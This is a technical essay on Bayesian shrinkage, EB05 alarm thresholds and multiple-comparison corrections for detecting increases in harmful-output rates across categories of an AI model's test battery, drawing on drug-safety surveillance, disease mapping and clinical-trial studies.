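A Bayesian rule flags a category if there is a high enough posterior probability that its harm ratio exceeds some value. Requiring EB05 to exceed 1 is the same as requiring a 95% probability that the ratio is above 1.

With a Gamma(2, 2) prior and an expected count of 2, six harmful outputs give an EB05 of 0.995, just below the threshold of 1, and seven give 1.17. The rule therefore flags a category only when it has at least seven harmful outputs. Compared with flagging at six, this cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 49% to 17%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a tripled rate from 55% to 39%.

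Little of this improvement comes from shrinkage. All 40 categories have the same expected count, so the EB05 rule is identical to a raw cutoff of seven, which a tester could have chosen without any model. Shrinkage makes a difference when exposures differ. Suppose the tester flags every raw ratio of 3 or more. In the 125-prompt category, a single harmful output would trigger a flag, and at least one appears in 22% of runs when the true ratio is 1. The EB05 rule would require four harmful outputs in that category, which occurs in about one in 7,500 such runs. But it would detect a tripled rate there less than 1% of the time.

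The 95% requirement also implies a judgment about costs. Bogdan and colleagues show that, to minimize expected cost, a tester should flag a category when the probability of a real effect exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed effect)

A threshold of 95% is right if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed harm. For serious harms, most testers would probably consider the missed harm worse. It makes more sense to require less certainty but test for a larger increase, because lowering the threshold alone would flag many increases that are too small to matter. Under the Gamma(2, 2) prior, 41% of categories already have a ratio above 1. Flagging a category when its rate has more likely than not doubled also requires seven harmful outputs in this example.

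Another option is to limit the expected share of flags that are false. The tester flags categories starting with the lowest posterior probability of no increase, and stops before the average probability among the flagged categories passes 5%. For the counts of 8, 7, 6 and 5, the probabilities are 0.8%, 2.1%, 5.1% and 11.1%. Their average is 4.8%, so this rule flags all four, whereas the EB05 rule flags only two. The 4.8% is only as reliable as the prior, because if every true ratio were 1, all four flags would be false.

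### The EB05 threshold of 2

Drug safety studies often require EB05 to be at least 2. The rule appears to come from *Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations* (2002), a paper about the FDA's database of spontaneous reports. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* describes the rule as a previously validated threshold that the FDA uses in routine surveillance.

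Other studies use different thresholds. *Pharmacovigilance analysis of central nervous system adverse events associated with sevoflurane*, a study of an anesthetic, uses a threshold of 1. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* uses 2 and also requires signals from three other methods, two of which need at least three reports.

In the example battery, an EB05 of 2 requires 12 harmful outputs where the tester expected two. If every true ratio were 1, this rule would raise a false alarm in about one battery in 18,000. But it would detect a tripled rate only 2% of the time and would miss a sixfold increase almost half the time.

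The threshold is much more useful with larger counts. If each category had 10,000 prompts and an expected count of 20, the rule would flag a category at 54 or more harmful outputs and would detect a tripled rate about 80% of the time. A regulator screening more than a million drug-event combinations also has more reason to set a strict threshold, because even a very low error rate produces many flags to review. A tester with 40 categories can easily review one or two false alarms.

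### The case against multiplicity corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that hierarchical models make corrections such as Bonferroni's unnecessary. They doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about falsely rejecting the hypothesis of zero effect than about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. They also argue that the usual corrections are inefficient because they leave the estimates where they are and widen the intervals, whereas a hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other.

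Their algebra shows why this reduces the number of significant differences. If each group's estimate has standard error σ_y and the true effects have standard deviation σ_θ, the model multiplies the z-score for the difference between two groups by

1 / √(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²)

If the standard error is twice the standard deviation of the true effects, this factor is 0.45. Shrinkage then reduces a z-score of 3, which would normally count as strong evidence, to 1.3.

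Gelman and colleagues compared an uncorrected classical analysis with a hierarchical model in 1,000 simulations based on eight schools that coached students for the SAT. They drew the true effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points and gave the estimates standard errors of 9 to 18 points. The classical analysis found at least one significant difference among the 28 pairs of schools in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. When the classical analysis found a significant difference, it got the direction right 63% of the time, compared with 89% for the hierarchical model.

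The adjustment also adapts to the data. When Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, which really do differ, the hierarchical model allowed more confident comparisons than an analysis with a false discovery rate correction.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) also conclude that hierarchical models need no adjustment, because they estimate all the parameters simultaneously. Their paper presents *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing AI evaluations. Simultaneous estimation is not a sufficient reason, because a single model with an independent flat prior for each category would also estimate everything at once, but it would shrink nothing and produce as many false alarms as separate tests. Any protection against false alarms comes from the shrinkage, which depends on the prior.

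### When borrowing adds false alarms

The school simulations compare groups with each other, whereas a tester usually compares each category with a fixed harm ratio of 1. This matters because moving estimates toward their common mean always reduces the differences between them, but moves them toward 1 only if the common mean is near 1.

Suppose a change in training has roughly tripled the harm rate in most categories, and the fitted prior is Gamma(6, 2), which has a mean of 3. EB05 then exceeds 1 once a category produces three harmful outputs. A category whose rate has not changed has a 32% chance of producing at least three, and so of being falsely flagged. Under the Gamma(2, 2) prior, that chance would be 0.45% with the same rule.

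A narrower prior makes the problem worse. Under Gamma(24, 8), which has the same mean but half the standard deviation, even a category with no harmful outputs has an EB05 of 1.65, so the rule would flag every unaffected category.

The false discovery rate would not show this. If harm rates had tripled in 36 categories and stayed the same in four, the rule with the Gamma(6, 2) prior would raise about 1.3 false alarms and more than 30 correct flags. Its false discovery rate would be only about 4%, even though it would flag about a third of the unchanged categories. A tester who wants to know whether the model has become worse overall might not mind, but one who is deciding which safeguards to rebuild, or whether a particular severe harm has increased, would be badly misled.

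Defenders of hierarchical models can reply that these flags are reasonable given the prior. If nearly all categories have tripled, a category with three harmful outputs probably has too. If the true ratios come from the model's prior, the posterior probabilities are correct on average, even for categories the tester selected because they looked bad. For example, if ratios followed Gamma(2, 2), the EB05 rule would flag about 1.4 categories per battery, and only about 1% of those flags would be false.

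That guarantee is an average over all the batteries that the prior could generate, and it does not hold if the prior is wrong. It also does not cover a particular battery in which every ratio is 1, where any flag is false and the chance of at least one is 17%. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more heavily on the statistical model, and that a classical correction may be reasonable when true effects are nearly zero, as with claims that attractive parents have more daughters.

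### A fitted prior can fail when nothing has changed

In practice the tester has to estimate the prior, and Bogdan and colleagues show how badly this can go. They simulated 200 tests at a time, with normally distributed noise and different shares of real signals. Each method flagged a test when the posterior probability of a signal exceeded 50%. These are the false discovery rates when the noise level was known:

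| Share of real signals | Plain empirical Bayes | Empirical Bayes with a prior on the share | Full Bayes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 93.1% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| 2.5% | 31.5% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

Plain empirical Bayes estimated everything by maximum likelihood. In simulations with no real signals, it produced false alarms 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 82% of all tests. This happened because a few large signals and many tiny ones can produce similar data. If the likelihood favors many tiny signals, the model treats every test as a signal and flags them all. The other two methods avoided this by using a prior that set the expected share of signals at about 3% of tests.

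This protection can also lead to missed signals. When the noise level was unknown and 80% of the tests were real signals, both methods with the informative prior missed nearly all of them. A prior based on the assumption that few harms have increased could fail in the same way after a general decline in safety.

The gamma-Poisson model has a similar weakness. The 17% figure for the EB05 rule assumes a prior fixed at Gamma(2, 2), perhaps taken from earlier releases. The tester might instead fit the prior to the battery itself. When every true ratio is 1, the counts often vary no more than Poisson noise would, and the best-fitting prior then puts all its weight on one value, the pooled harm ratio. If that ratio is 1.03, for example, every category has an EB05 of 1.03 and the rule flags all 40. The rule would flag every category in this way in about a quarter of batteries.

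Fixing the prior mean at 1 prevents false alarms caused by a chance rise in the pooled ratio. Requiring EB05 to exceed 1.3 prevents most of these, because the pooled ratio rarely rises that far by chance when the tester expects 80 harmful outputs in total. A full Bayesian fit would also help, since it allows for uncertainty in the pooled ratio.

### Evidence from drug safety simulations

The most extensive test of these rules on drug data gave more favorable results. Tan and colleagues simulated tables resembling the reports on cholesterol drugs in the paper that proposed the reference-cell estimate of expected counts. They ran 85 scenarios of 1,000 tables each, varying the number of real signals, their strength (from 1.2 to 4), and the share of structural zeros. A method flagged a cell when the posterior probability that its ratio was at least 1.001 exceeded 95%, which is almost the same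 as requiring EB05 to exceed 1.

| Method | False discovery rate | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible priors (general gamma, Koenker-Mizera, Efron) | Within 5% | Similar to most others |
| Two-component gamma | Within 5% | Lower with many signals and many structural zeros |
| Single gamma, with a further correction | Within 5% | Similar to most others |
| BCPNN, with a further correction | Sometimes above 5% | Similar to the flexible priors |

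BCPNN is an older Bayesian method that shrinks each cell separately and does not learn a prior from the whole table. Its results support the view that learning from the other cells helps control false alarms.

However, these simulations added a false discovery rate correction to the single gamma, the most suitable of these priors for 40 categories, so its good result does not show that shrinkage alone is enough. Even with the correction, the single gamma raised about 40% more flags than the two-component prior on the real reports for 1,491 adverse events, where nobody knows which flags are false.

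The simulated tables were also well suited to shrinkage. At most 12 of the 252 cells outside the reference row and column contained real signals, so the common mean stayed near 1. Tan and colleagues ran versions in which the true ratios varied randomly, but in cells without signals they varied only downward. They did not test a table in which most ratios had risen, the case in which borrowing causes the most false alarms.

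### Evidence from clinical trials

Lee's simulation is closer in size to a harm battery. It compares a hierarchical model to the Bonferroni correction and two less strict corrections in trials with one to ten endpoints, which are the outcomes that could each show that a treatment works. Each endpoint had 85 or 100 patients. The response rate was 35% without an effect and 50% with one. With the hierarchical model, Lee declared success when the posterior probability of an effect exceeded 98.5%, regardless of the number of endpoints.

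Without any adjustment, the hierarchical model's familywise error rate stayed below 2.5% and fell as the number of endpoints grew. The model also had the highest power and was the only method whose chance of detecting every effect increased with more endpoints. Lee concludes that the threshold needs no adjustment for the number of endpoints.

But Lee measured errors only when the treatment affected no endpoint, and measured power only when it affected all of them. In both cases, every endpoint has the same true response rate, so each one benefits from the data on the others. The simulation does not include the difficult case, a mixture such as a treatment that works on nine endpoints but not the tenth, so it cannot show how often the model would give a false positive on the tenth.

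In another of Lee's examples, a trial of a medical device has to show that fewer than 12% of patients suffer a harmful event, and the analysis borrows from an earlier pilot study in which 5% did. Without borrowing, a device with a true rate of exactly 12% passes 2.25% of the time. That figure rises as the pilot data get more weight, and the same formulas give about 27% when the pilot data count as much as the new data. Lee considers such an increase acceptable only if the two studies are exchangeable.

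Researchers have found the same pattern in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients. In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) note that borrowing information across groups can improve power and precision, particularly in small samples, but can also bias estimates and inflate error rates.

On this evidence, a hierarchical model can replace a separate correction when few categories have changed and the prior mean is near 1. A tester does not know in advance whether both conditions will hold for a new AI model, so the threshold needs its own check.

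### Calibrating a threshold by simulation

*Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* recommends using simulations to set the decision criteria. Lee describes a procedure that adapts easily to harm batteries. It generates the true effects from one distribution, the sampling prior, and analyzes the simulated data with another, the fitting prior. Keeping the two separate lets the tester see what happens when the model's assumptions are wrong.

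The tester should first set limits on false alarms. For example, the tester might accept a false alarm in at most 20% of batteries if nothing has changed, and flags on at most 5% of unaffected categories if many others have worsened. The tester should also decide how large an increase the battery needs to detect. Severe harms may justify looser limits on false alarms.

Lee generates null data with every effect exactly at the boundary between success and failure, which for a harm battery means a ratio of 1 in all 40 categories. The tester should include this scenario, but a model that borrows information across categories is most likely to raise a false alarm in an unaffected category when rates in the others have risen. The tester should therefore also simulate batteries in which rates have tripled in four, 20 or 36 categories, and one in which rates have risen fivefold in two.

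Each simulated battery should go through the same steps as the real one. That includes generating new counts for the old model, because E is not exact, and refitting the prior each time if the tester plans to fit it to the real data. If the simulation kept the prior at Gamma(2, 2), the tester would not see that a fitted prior can cause all 40 categories to be flagged at once.

In the earlier example of 200 prompts with five outputs each and a correlation of 0.6, analyzing the outputs as independent raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 17% to 93%. These figures assume that every true ratio is 1 and that the tester uses the EB05 rule with a Gamma(2, 2) prior. Dividing both counts by 3.4, as before, lowers this chance to about 8%, but the rule then requires 14 harmful outputs instead of seven to raise an alarm.

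For each scenario, the tester records all four error measures over a range of thresholds. Lee reports that trial designers typically run 10,000 or 100,000 simulations. With 10,000, the margin of error on a false alarm rate of 5% is about 0.4 percentage points. The tester then chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limits in every plausible scenario.

If no threshold works, the rule itself may need to change. One option is to require a minimum number of harmful outputs in the category itself, like the three-report minimum in drug safety. In the battery where the rates of most categories had tripled, a minimum of five would cut the share of unaffected categories flagged from 32% to 5%, but sensitivity to a tripled rate would fall from 94% to 71%.

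The tester should settle the threshold and the prior before running the new model, as with the baseline and the groups. Lee gives the same advice for trials.

The alarm rule needs to be recalibrated when the size of the battery changes. With 2,000 prompts per category instead of 1,000, and a Gamma(2, 2) prior, EB05 exceeds 1 when a category expected to produce four harmful outputs produces nine. More data means less shrinkage, so the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed rises from 17% to 58%. Raising the EB05 threshold to 1.2 moves the cutoff to 11 harmful outputs and lowers that chance to 11%. Sensitivity to a tripled rate is then 65%, compared with 39% for the smaller battery.

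## When shrinkage hides a real harm

Shrinkage can hide a category that has become much worse. If that category has few prompts, its estimate moves toward the average of categories that are fine, and the tester may never investigate it. Alarm rules mostly guard against the opposite error, which is flagging categories that have not changed.

### A high count in a small category

Suppose the 125-prompt category in the example battery, with an expected count of 0.25, produces three harmful outputs. The raw harm ratio is 12. If the true ratio were 1, only 0.2% of runs would produce three or more harmful outputs. But under the Gamma(2, 2) prior, the posterior is Gamma(5, 2.25), with a mean of 2.2 and an EB05 of 0.88, so a tester who requires EB05 to exceed 1 would not flag the category.

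This happens because the prior puts only about one harm ratio in a billion above 12, so the calculation treats most of the excess as chance. A higher count would not reduce the shrinkage, because the raw ratio has a weight of 11% in this category whatever the count. Even if the true ratio were 12, the category would produce the four harmful outputs needed for a flag only 35% of the time.

A mixture prior can behave differently. Suppose 95% of categories come from an ordinary component, Gamma(20, 20), with a mean of 1, and 5% come from a rare component, Gamma(2, 0.2), with a mean of 10. Three harmful outputs are about 60 times as likely under the rare component (13.5%) as under the ordinary one (0.23%). The prior odds were 19 to 1 against the rare component, so the posterior odds are 60 to 19 in its favor, a probability of 76%. The posterior mean is 11.1 under the rare component and 1.1 under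 the ordinary one, and the weighted average is 8.7.

| Harmful outputs | Raw harm ratio | Mean under Gamma(2, 2) | Probability of rare component | Mean under mixture | EB05 under mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 6% | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 28% | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.2 | 76% | 8.7 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.7 | 97% | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The mixture shrinks the estimate less than the single gamma does, but with three harmful outputs the EB05 rule still doesn't flag the category, because it has a 24% chance of being ordinary. A rule based on the probability of a large increase works better here. The probability that the ratio exceeds 4 is 73% under the mixture and 5% under the single gamma. Flagging a category when there is more than a 50% chance that its rate has at least doubled would work under either prior, but only just under the single gamma, where the probability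 is 53%.

These results depend on the rare component, which is the part of the prior that the tester knows least about:

| Rare component | Mean with three harmful outputs | Mean with one harmful output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of categories, mean ratio 10 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% of categories, mean ratio 10 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 1% of categories, mean ratio 10 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 5% of categories, mean ratio 3, Gamma(6, 2) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
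| None | 1.1 | 1.0 |

If the rare component's share is too high, a single harmful output gives an estimate above 2, even though an unchanged category of this size produces one fairly often. If the share is zero, the mixture hides the outlier more thoroughly than the single gamma did. A tester could easily get a share of zero by fitting the prior to an earlier release, since 13% of 40-category batteries would contain no category from a component with a 5% share. Setting a minimum share is a simple precaution. With a minimum of 2%, the estimate for three harmful outputs would be at least 6.6, provided the rest of the rare component is about right.

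### Isolated high-risk areas in disease maps

Epidemiologists who map disease have a similar problem, because small areas have few cases. In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) simulated maps of 532 wards in Yorkshire, England, with realistic expected case counts. In one set of maps, five isolated wards had a raised risk and every other ward had a relative risk of 1. The standard model shrank each ward's estimate toward both its neighbors and the overall mean. Its alarm rule flagged a ward when the estimated probability that its relative risk was above 1 exceeded 80%. The mixture model sorted wards into risk classes and estimated the number of classes from the data.

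These are averages over 100 maps for one isolated ward with a true ratio of 3:

| Expected cases | Estimated ratio, standard model | Detected by standard model | Estimated ratio, mixture model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.92 | 1.15 | 40% | 1.25 |
| 3.84 | 1.28 | 66% | 1.88 |
| 7.68 | 1.46 | 98% | 2.78 |
| 19.2 | 1.79 | 100% | 3.02 |

The first row is close to a 1,000-prompt category in the example battery, where the tester expects two harmful outputs. The standard model missed the tripled risk more than half the time. With four times as many expected cases, it almost always detected the risk, but its estimate was still about half the true value. A tester should therefore use the posterior probability to decide whether to flag a category, but should not use the posterior mean to measure how bad the harm is.

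Isolation made a raised risk harder to detect. The standard model detected a tripled risk 74% of the time in an isolated ward with 5.4 expected cases, but 95% of the time in a cluster of four neighboring wards that averaged the same number of expected cases. A new harm that affects only one category is isolated in the same way.

The mixture model did much better when it had enough data, but Richardson and colleagues found it hard to choose an alarm rule for it. A rule that worked well on maps with a few raised wards wrongly flagged up to 52% of the normal wards on maps with 20 raised clusters.

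They regard the caution of these models as a strength because it helps avoid false alarms, but they also call the models seriously underpowered for the small risks typical of environmental hazards. They recommend a focused test instead of a map when investigators already suspect a particular source. A developer who is already worried about one category has a similar reason to test it separately.

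### Death rates at small hospitals

In the disease maps, the wards with raised risk were chosen at random. Shrinkage does more damage when small units tend to be worse than large ones, which was the issue in a dispute over hospital ratings. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, published death rates from a model that shrank each hospital's rate toward the national average, most strongly for hospitals with few patients. In 2010, Jeffrey Silber and colleagues analyzed about 208,000 heart attack patients at about 3,600 hospitals and found that the model understated death rates at low-volume hospitals, which tend to have worse results.

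Suppose a hospital has 20 patients, the national death rate is 15%, and the model assumes that true rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The hospital's own data then get a weight of only 6%. If the true rate at hospitals of this size is 20%, their estimates will average about 15.3%.

Silber and colleagues recommended adding patient volume to the model, so that small hospitals would shrink toward a rate typical of small hospitals. A good small hospital then gets a worse rating because of the results at other small hospitals. But raw rates would be an even worse guide to individual hospitals, because a hospital with ten patients and a true death rate of 15% has a 20% chance of recording no deaths.

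The small categories in a harm battery may also differ from the large ones. For example, harms that need expert-written prompts may respond differently to a change in training. If they do, shrinking their estimates toward the mean of the large categories introduces a bias that recurs with every release.

### Heavy tails, limits and unshrunken estimates

Another remedy is a heavy-tailed prior, which puts most effects near zero but allows a few to be very large. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, use a version of the horseshoe prior for drug effects in subgroups of patients. Leaving out a term that restrains the largest effects, the prior for effect k is

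β_k ~ N(0, τ²λ_k²)

All effects share the scale τ, and a small τ pulls them all toward zero. Each λ_k has a half-Cauchy distribution, whose tail is heavy enough that an occasional effect is shrunk only a little.

Heavy-tailed priors have shown a modest benefit. In simulated trials of a drug that failed in one subgroup, the horseshoe prior identified that subgroup as the worst 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a normal prior. A heavy tail helps only when the data are strong enough to rule out chance. When Richardson and colleagues tried a heavier-tailed version of their standard model, the estimate for the isolated ward with a true ratio of 3 rose from 1.79 to 2.22 with 19.2 expected cases, but only from 1.15 to 1.16 with 1.92 expected cases.

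Efron and Morris, whose estimator underrated Roberto Clemente, proposed a limited translation rule, which lets shrinkage move an estimate no more than a chosen number of standard errors from its raw value. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate would have been about .33 instead of .290, much closer to his later average of .346. For the category with three harmful outputs, the raw ratio of 12 has a standard error of √3/0.25 = 6.9, so the same limit would give an estimate of 5.1 instead of 2.2.

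The rule limits how far shrinkage can move any one estimate, but it reduces total error less than full shrinkage does. It was designed for normally distributed noise and gives little protection at the lowest counts. With a single harmful output, the standard error is as large as the raw ratio, so the limit has no effect.

The simplest protection is to report an unshrunken analysis alongside the shrunken one. For three harmful outputs against 0.25 expected, the exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from 2.5 to 35. The tester could also flag any category with a p-value below 0.25%, whatever its EB05. In the 1,000-prompt categories, the p-value rule would add no flags, because it requires eight harmful outputs and the EB05 rule requires seven. In the 125-prompt category, it would lower the number required from four to three. Even with 40 categories of that size, the p-value rule would raise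 at least one false alarm in only about 8% of batteries in which nothing had changed.

Shrunken and unshrunken estimates can disagree about whether a treatment helps or harms a subgroup. Wolbers and colleagues reanalyzed a lymphoma trial in which the new treatment cut the overall rate of progression or death by about a third (hazard ratio 0.66). Among low-risk patients, who had only 40 such events, the unshrunken hazard ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm. Six shrunken estimates, from different models and priors, ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, which suggests benefit. The unshrunken 95% interval, from 0.63 to 2.19, is consistent with either benefit or harm. A reader who saw only the shrunken estimates would not know that the estimate from the low-risk patients' data alone was in the direction of harm.

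### Intervals that are right on average

A shrunken estimate's interval may be too narrow to include the true ratio. Armstrong and colleagues found that when the true effects are not normally distributed, the usual 95% intervals may contain as few as 74% of the true effects. The risk is greatest when shrinkage is strong. As a rule of thumb, coverage stays within five percentage points of the intended level if each unit's own data get a weight of at least 0.3, but the data in the 125-prompt category get a weight of only 0.11.

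Robust intervals keep the shrunken estimate at the center but use a larger margin. The margin is just large enough to give 95% coverage under the distribution of true effects that, for a given variance, would make the intervals miss most often. The recommended version also uses the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. At a weight of 0.11, the robust interval that uses only the variance is about 1.8 times as wide as the usual shrunken interval but still 39% narrower than the unshrunken one.

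But the 95% coverage is an average over all categories. In this example, the worst-case distribution puts about 95% of categories exactly at the mean and the other 5% more than four standard deviations away. The robust intervals then contain the true value for nearly every ordinary category but for almost none of the unusual ones, which the tester most needs to find.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They cite a result that no method could reduce the expected length of the intervals by more than 15% if every interval had to reach 95% coverage for its own unit. They also argue that anyone who uses shrinkage has already put the accuracy of the group ahead of the accuracy of individual estimates. That priority is reasonable for comparing US neighborhoods, as they do, but much less reasonable for finding one dangerous category.

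Published simulations show how large the gap can be. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, adapted the robust intervals to estimate the effect of hormone therapy on heart disease in 30 subgroups of women. In simulated trials with 8,000 women, average coverage was between 93% and 95%, depending on the version of the method. In the worst-covered subgroup, it was between 9% and 48%. (The paper prints the same average figures in another table as minimum coverage for smaller trials, so one of those tables may be a misprint.)

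Wolbers and colleagues report a smaller gap. They simulated trials with 25 overlapping subgroups and a drug that worked in all but one. Average coverage was between 94% and 96% for every shrinkage method. The table gives the results for the subgroup in which the drug failed and for whichever subgroup looked worst in each trial, with ranges covering different priors.

| Method | Picked out the failing subgroup | Coverage in the failing subgroup | Coverage in the worst-looking subgroup |
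| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shrinkage | 51% | 95% | 81% |
| Shrinkage, one patient characteristic at a time | 63–67% | 82–93% | 91–93% |
| Shrinkage, all characteristics together | 65% | 73–81% | 89–92% |

Shrinkage made the intervals for the failing subgroup less reliable but identified that subgroup more often. It also gave better intervals for whichever subgroup looked worst. A tester could reasonably rank categories by their shrunken estimates, then check the intervals with and without shrinkage for those near the top. But shrinkage may not improve the ranking of a category as small as the 125-prompt one, which has about 0.3% of the battery's outputs, whereas the failing subgroup had 30% of the patients.

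### Taking severity into account

Squared error penalizes a mistake in the estimate for rude jokes as much as an equal mistake for weapons. Giving the weapons category more weight in the total does not change its estimate, because the posterior mean minimizes each category's expected squared error whatever the weight. Severity has to be part of the decision rule or of an error measure that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

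The loss formula from Bogdan and colleagues offers one way to do this. Suppose the tester wants to find categories with a harm ratio above 4. If a missed harm is as bad as a false alarm, the tester should flag a category when the probability of such a ratio exceeds 50%. Under the mixture prior, the 125-prompt category reaches this threshold with three harmful outputs. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. Two harmful outputs are then enough, since they give a probability of 25%, while one gives 4.1%. Three harmful outputs give 5.5% even under the Gamma(2, 2) prior, so the tester would flag the category under either prior.

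The lower threshold produces more false alarms. An unchanged category of this size produces two or more harmful outputs in 2.6% of runs. If the battery had ten such categories, nearly a quarter of its runs would raise at least one false alarm even when no category had changed. That rate may be acceptable for severe harms if experts can review the flagged outputs quickly.

Severity also affects which figure to report. If underestimating a ratio is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best single estimate is the 95th percentile of the posterior. With three harmful outputs, that percentile is 4.1 under the single gamma and about 19 under the mixture. For a severe harm, the tester should report the 95th percentile as well as EB05.

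### When a category should stand outside the pool

Some categories' estimates should not borrow from other categories at all, most clearly when the harm is so severe that one confirmed output would be enough to delay the release. The tester then needs to read the output and find out how the model produced it, and a shrunken harm ratio adds little to the decision to delay.

A category should also stay out of the pool if there is good reason to think that the other categories provide little information about it. For example, the developer may have rebuilt the safeguards for that harm alone, or the category may depend on tools that the model does not use in the rest of the test battery. A category with a different grader or a fixed maximum rate should also stay out, because its ratio measures something different from the other categories' ratios.

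One intermediate option is to leave selected effects unshrunken within a larger model. Wolbers and colleagues let analysts do this, for instance, when a biological marker is directly linked to the drug's target. Another option is to add a predictor that marks the expert-written categories. Armstrong and colleagues note that their intervals then keep their average coverage among units that share a predictor value, but this guarantee requires many units.

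Merging small severe categories would give larger counts, but it can hide a harm. DuMouchel warns that combining related drug side effects into a single outcome may hide the few that the drug really causes.

Testers should choose the excluded categories, like the baseline and the groups, before running the new model. They should also leave these categories out of the data used to fit the prior, because a very high count in one of them would weaken the shrinkage that protects the other categories from false alarms.

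An excluded category needs enough prompts to support a conclusion by itself. Suppose the tester accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm. With 125 prompts, a flag requires three harmful outputs, and the tester would detect a fourfold increase in the harm rate only 8% of the time. With 1,125 prompts, a flag requires seven harmful outputs, and the chance of detection rises to 79%.

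## Performance on known side effects of drugs

Drug reports don't establish which side effects are real, so researchers test screening methods on side effects that doctors and regulators recognized later. They apply each method to old reports and check how many of those side effects it would have flagged, how early, and how many other flags it would have raised. They can't count a method's mistakes exactly, as they could in a simulation where they decide which effects are real.

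### How the comparisons work

A test of this kind needs a reference set of drug-event pairs, including some that the researchers treat as real side effects and usually others they treat as unrelated. The researchers run several methods on the same database, often one month or quarter at a time, using only the reports that had arrived by then. Besides sensitivity, they measure precision, the share of a method's flags that are real. They also measure time to detection by comparing the date of the first flag with that of an official step, such as a change to the drug's label. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) used this design in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) to find out whether a simple ratio would have revealed safety problems earlier, and how much extra work it would have caused.

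Every source of real drug and side effect pairs has weaknesses. Companies sometimes add a side effect to a label for legal reasons, without good evidence that the drug causes it. *Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods* (Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues, 2012) used 243 investigations opened by a French expert committee. A method tested on that list gets credit for agreeing with the experts, but none for finding a real side effect that they overlooked.

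False pairs are harder to establish because a side effect that nobody has confirmed may still be real. Haguinet and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding events from the same narrow medical group as any newly labeled side effect. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* describes another widely used set, from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, which has 165 real and 234 false pairs covering 181 drugs and four outcomes.

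Precision depends heavily on the proportion of real pairs in the reference set. Suppose a method flags 50% of real pairs and 10% of false ones. On a set with 165 real and 234 false pairs, 78% of its flags would be correct. In a database where only 2% of pairs are real, 9% would be. Precision figures from different reference sets are therefore not comparable. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste et al., 2022), a review of screening in routinely collected health data, found no gold standard set that could solve this problem.

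### Shrunken scores against a simple ratio

The usual alternative to shrinkage is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention an event by the same share for all other drugs. If 5% of a drug's reports mention a rash, compared with 1% for other drugs, the PRR is 5, whether the drug has 20 reports or 20,000.

Hauben and Reich (2004), in *Safety Related Drug-Labelling Changes*, tested both approaches on 136 side effects that the FDA had approved for addition to the labels of 39 drugs in the second half of 2001. The PRR rule required a ratio above 2 and a chi-squared statistic above 4. The gamma-Poisson rule required an EB05 of at least 2. The PRR flagged 77 of the side effects, and the gamma-Poisson score flagged 40, all of which the PRR also flagged. Those that only the PRR flagged included aplastic anemia, kidney failure and Stevens-Johnson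 syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction, as well as less serious effects such as flatulence and misdirected eyelashes.

This comparison measured only sensitivity, since every pair on the list was a label change. *An Evaluation of Three Signal-Detection Algorithms* (Hochberg, Hauben and colleagues, 2009) counted how many flags had supporting evidence. It covered 35 drugs, mostly approved between 2000 and 2004, and accepted any mention of a side effect in labels, journals, regulatory announcements or a British prescribing guide, however weak the evidence. The count left out side effects already known at approval. The urn model in the table treats reports as random draws and measures how surprising each count would be.

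| Method | Flags | Flags with outside support | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma-Poisson | 763 | 89 | 11.7% |
| Urn model | 1,562 | 175 | 11.2% |
| PRR | 3,616 | 296 | 8.2% |

The gamma-Poisson score produced 2,646 fewer unsupported flags than the PRR but also 207 fewer supported ones, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Of its 763 flags, 89 were supported, compared with about 62 expected in a random selection of 763 PRR flags. But the urn model found almost twice as many supported side effects as the gamma-Poisson score, and the difference in their precision was not statistically significant.

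### Separating the method from the threshold

Neither study shows how much shrinkage contributed, because the rules also differed in how much evidence they required. In the example battery, with an expected count of 2, the PRR rule that Hauben and Reich used would flag a category at about six harmful outputs, while an EB05 threshold of 2 would require about twelve. Lowering the EB05 threshold to just under 1 would reduce that requirement to about six. Hauben and Reich acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of shrinkage from the effect of requiring more evidence. Their gamma-Poisson scores also adjusted for age, sex and year of report.

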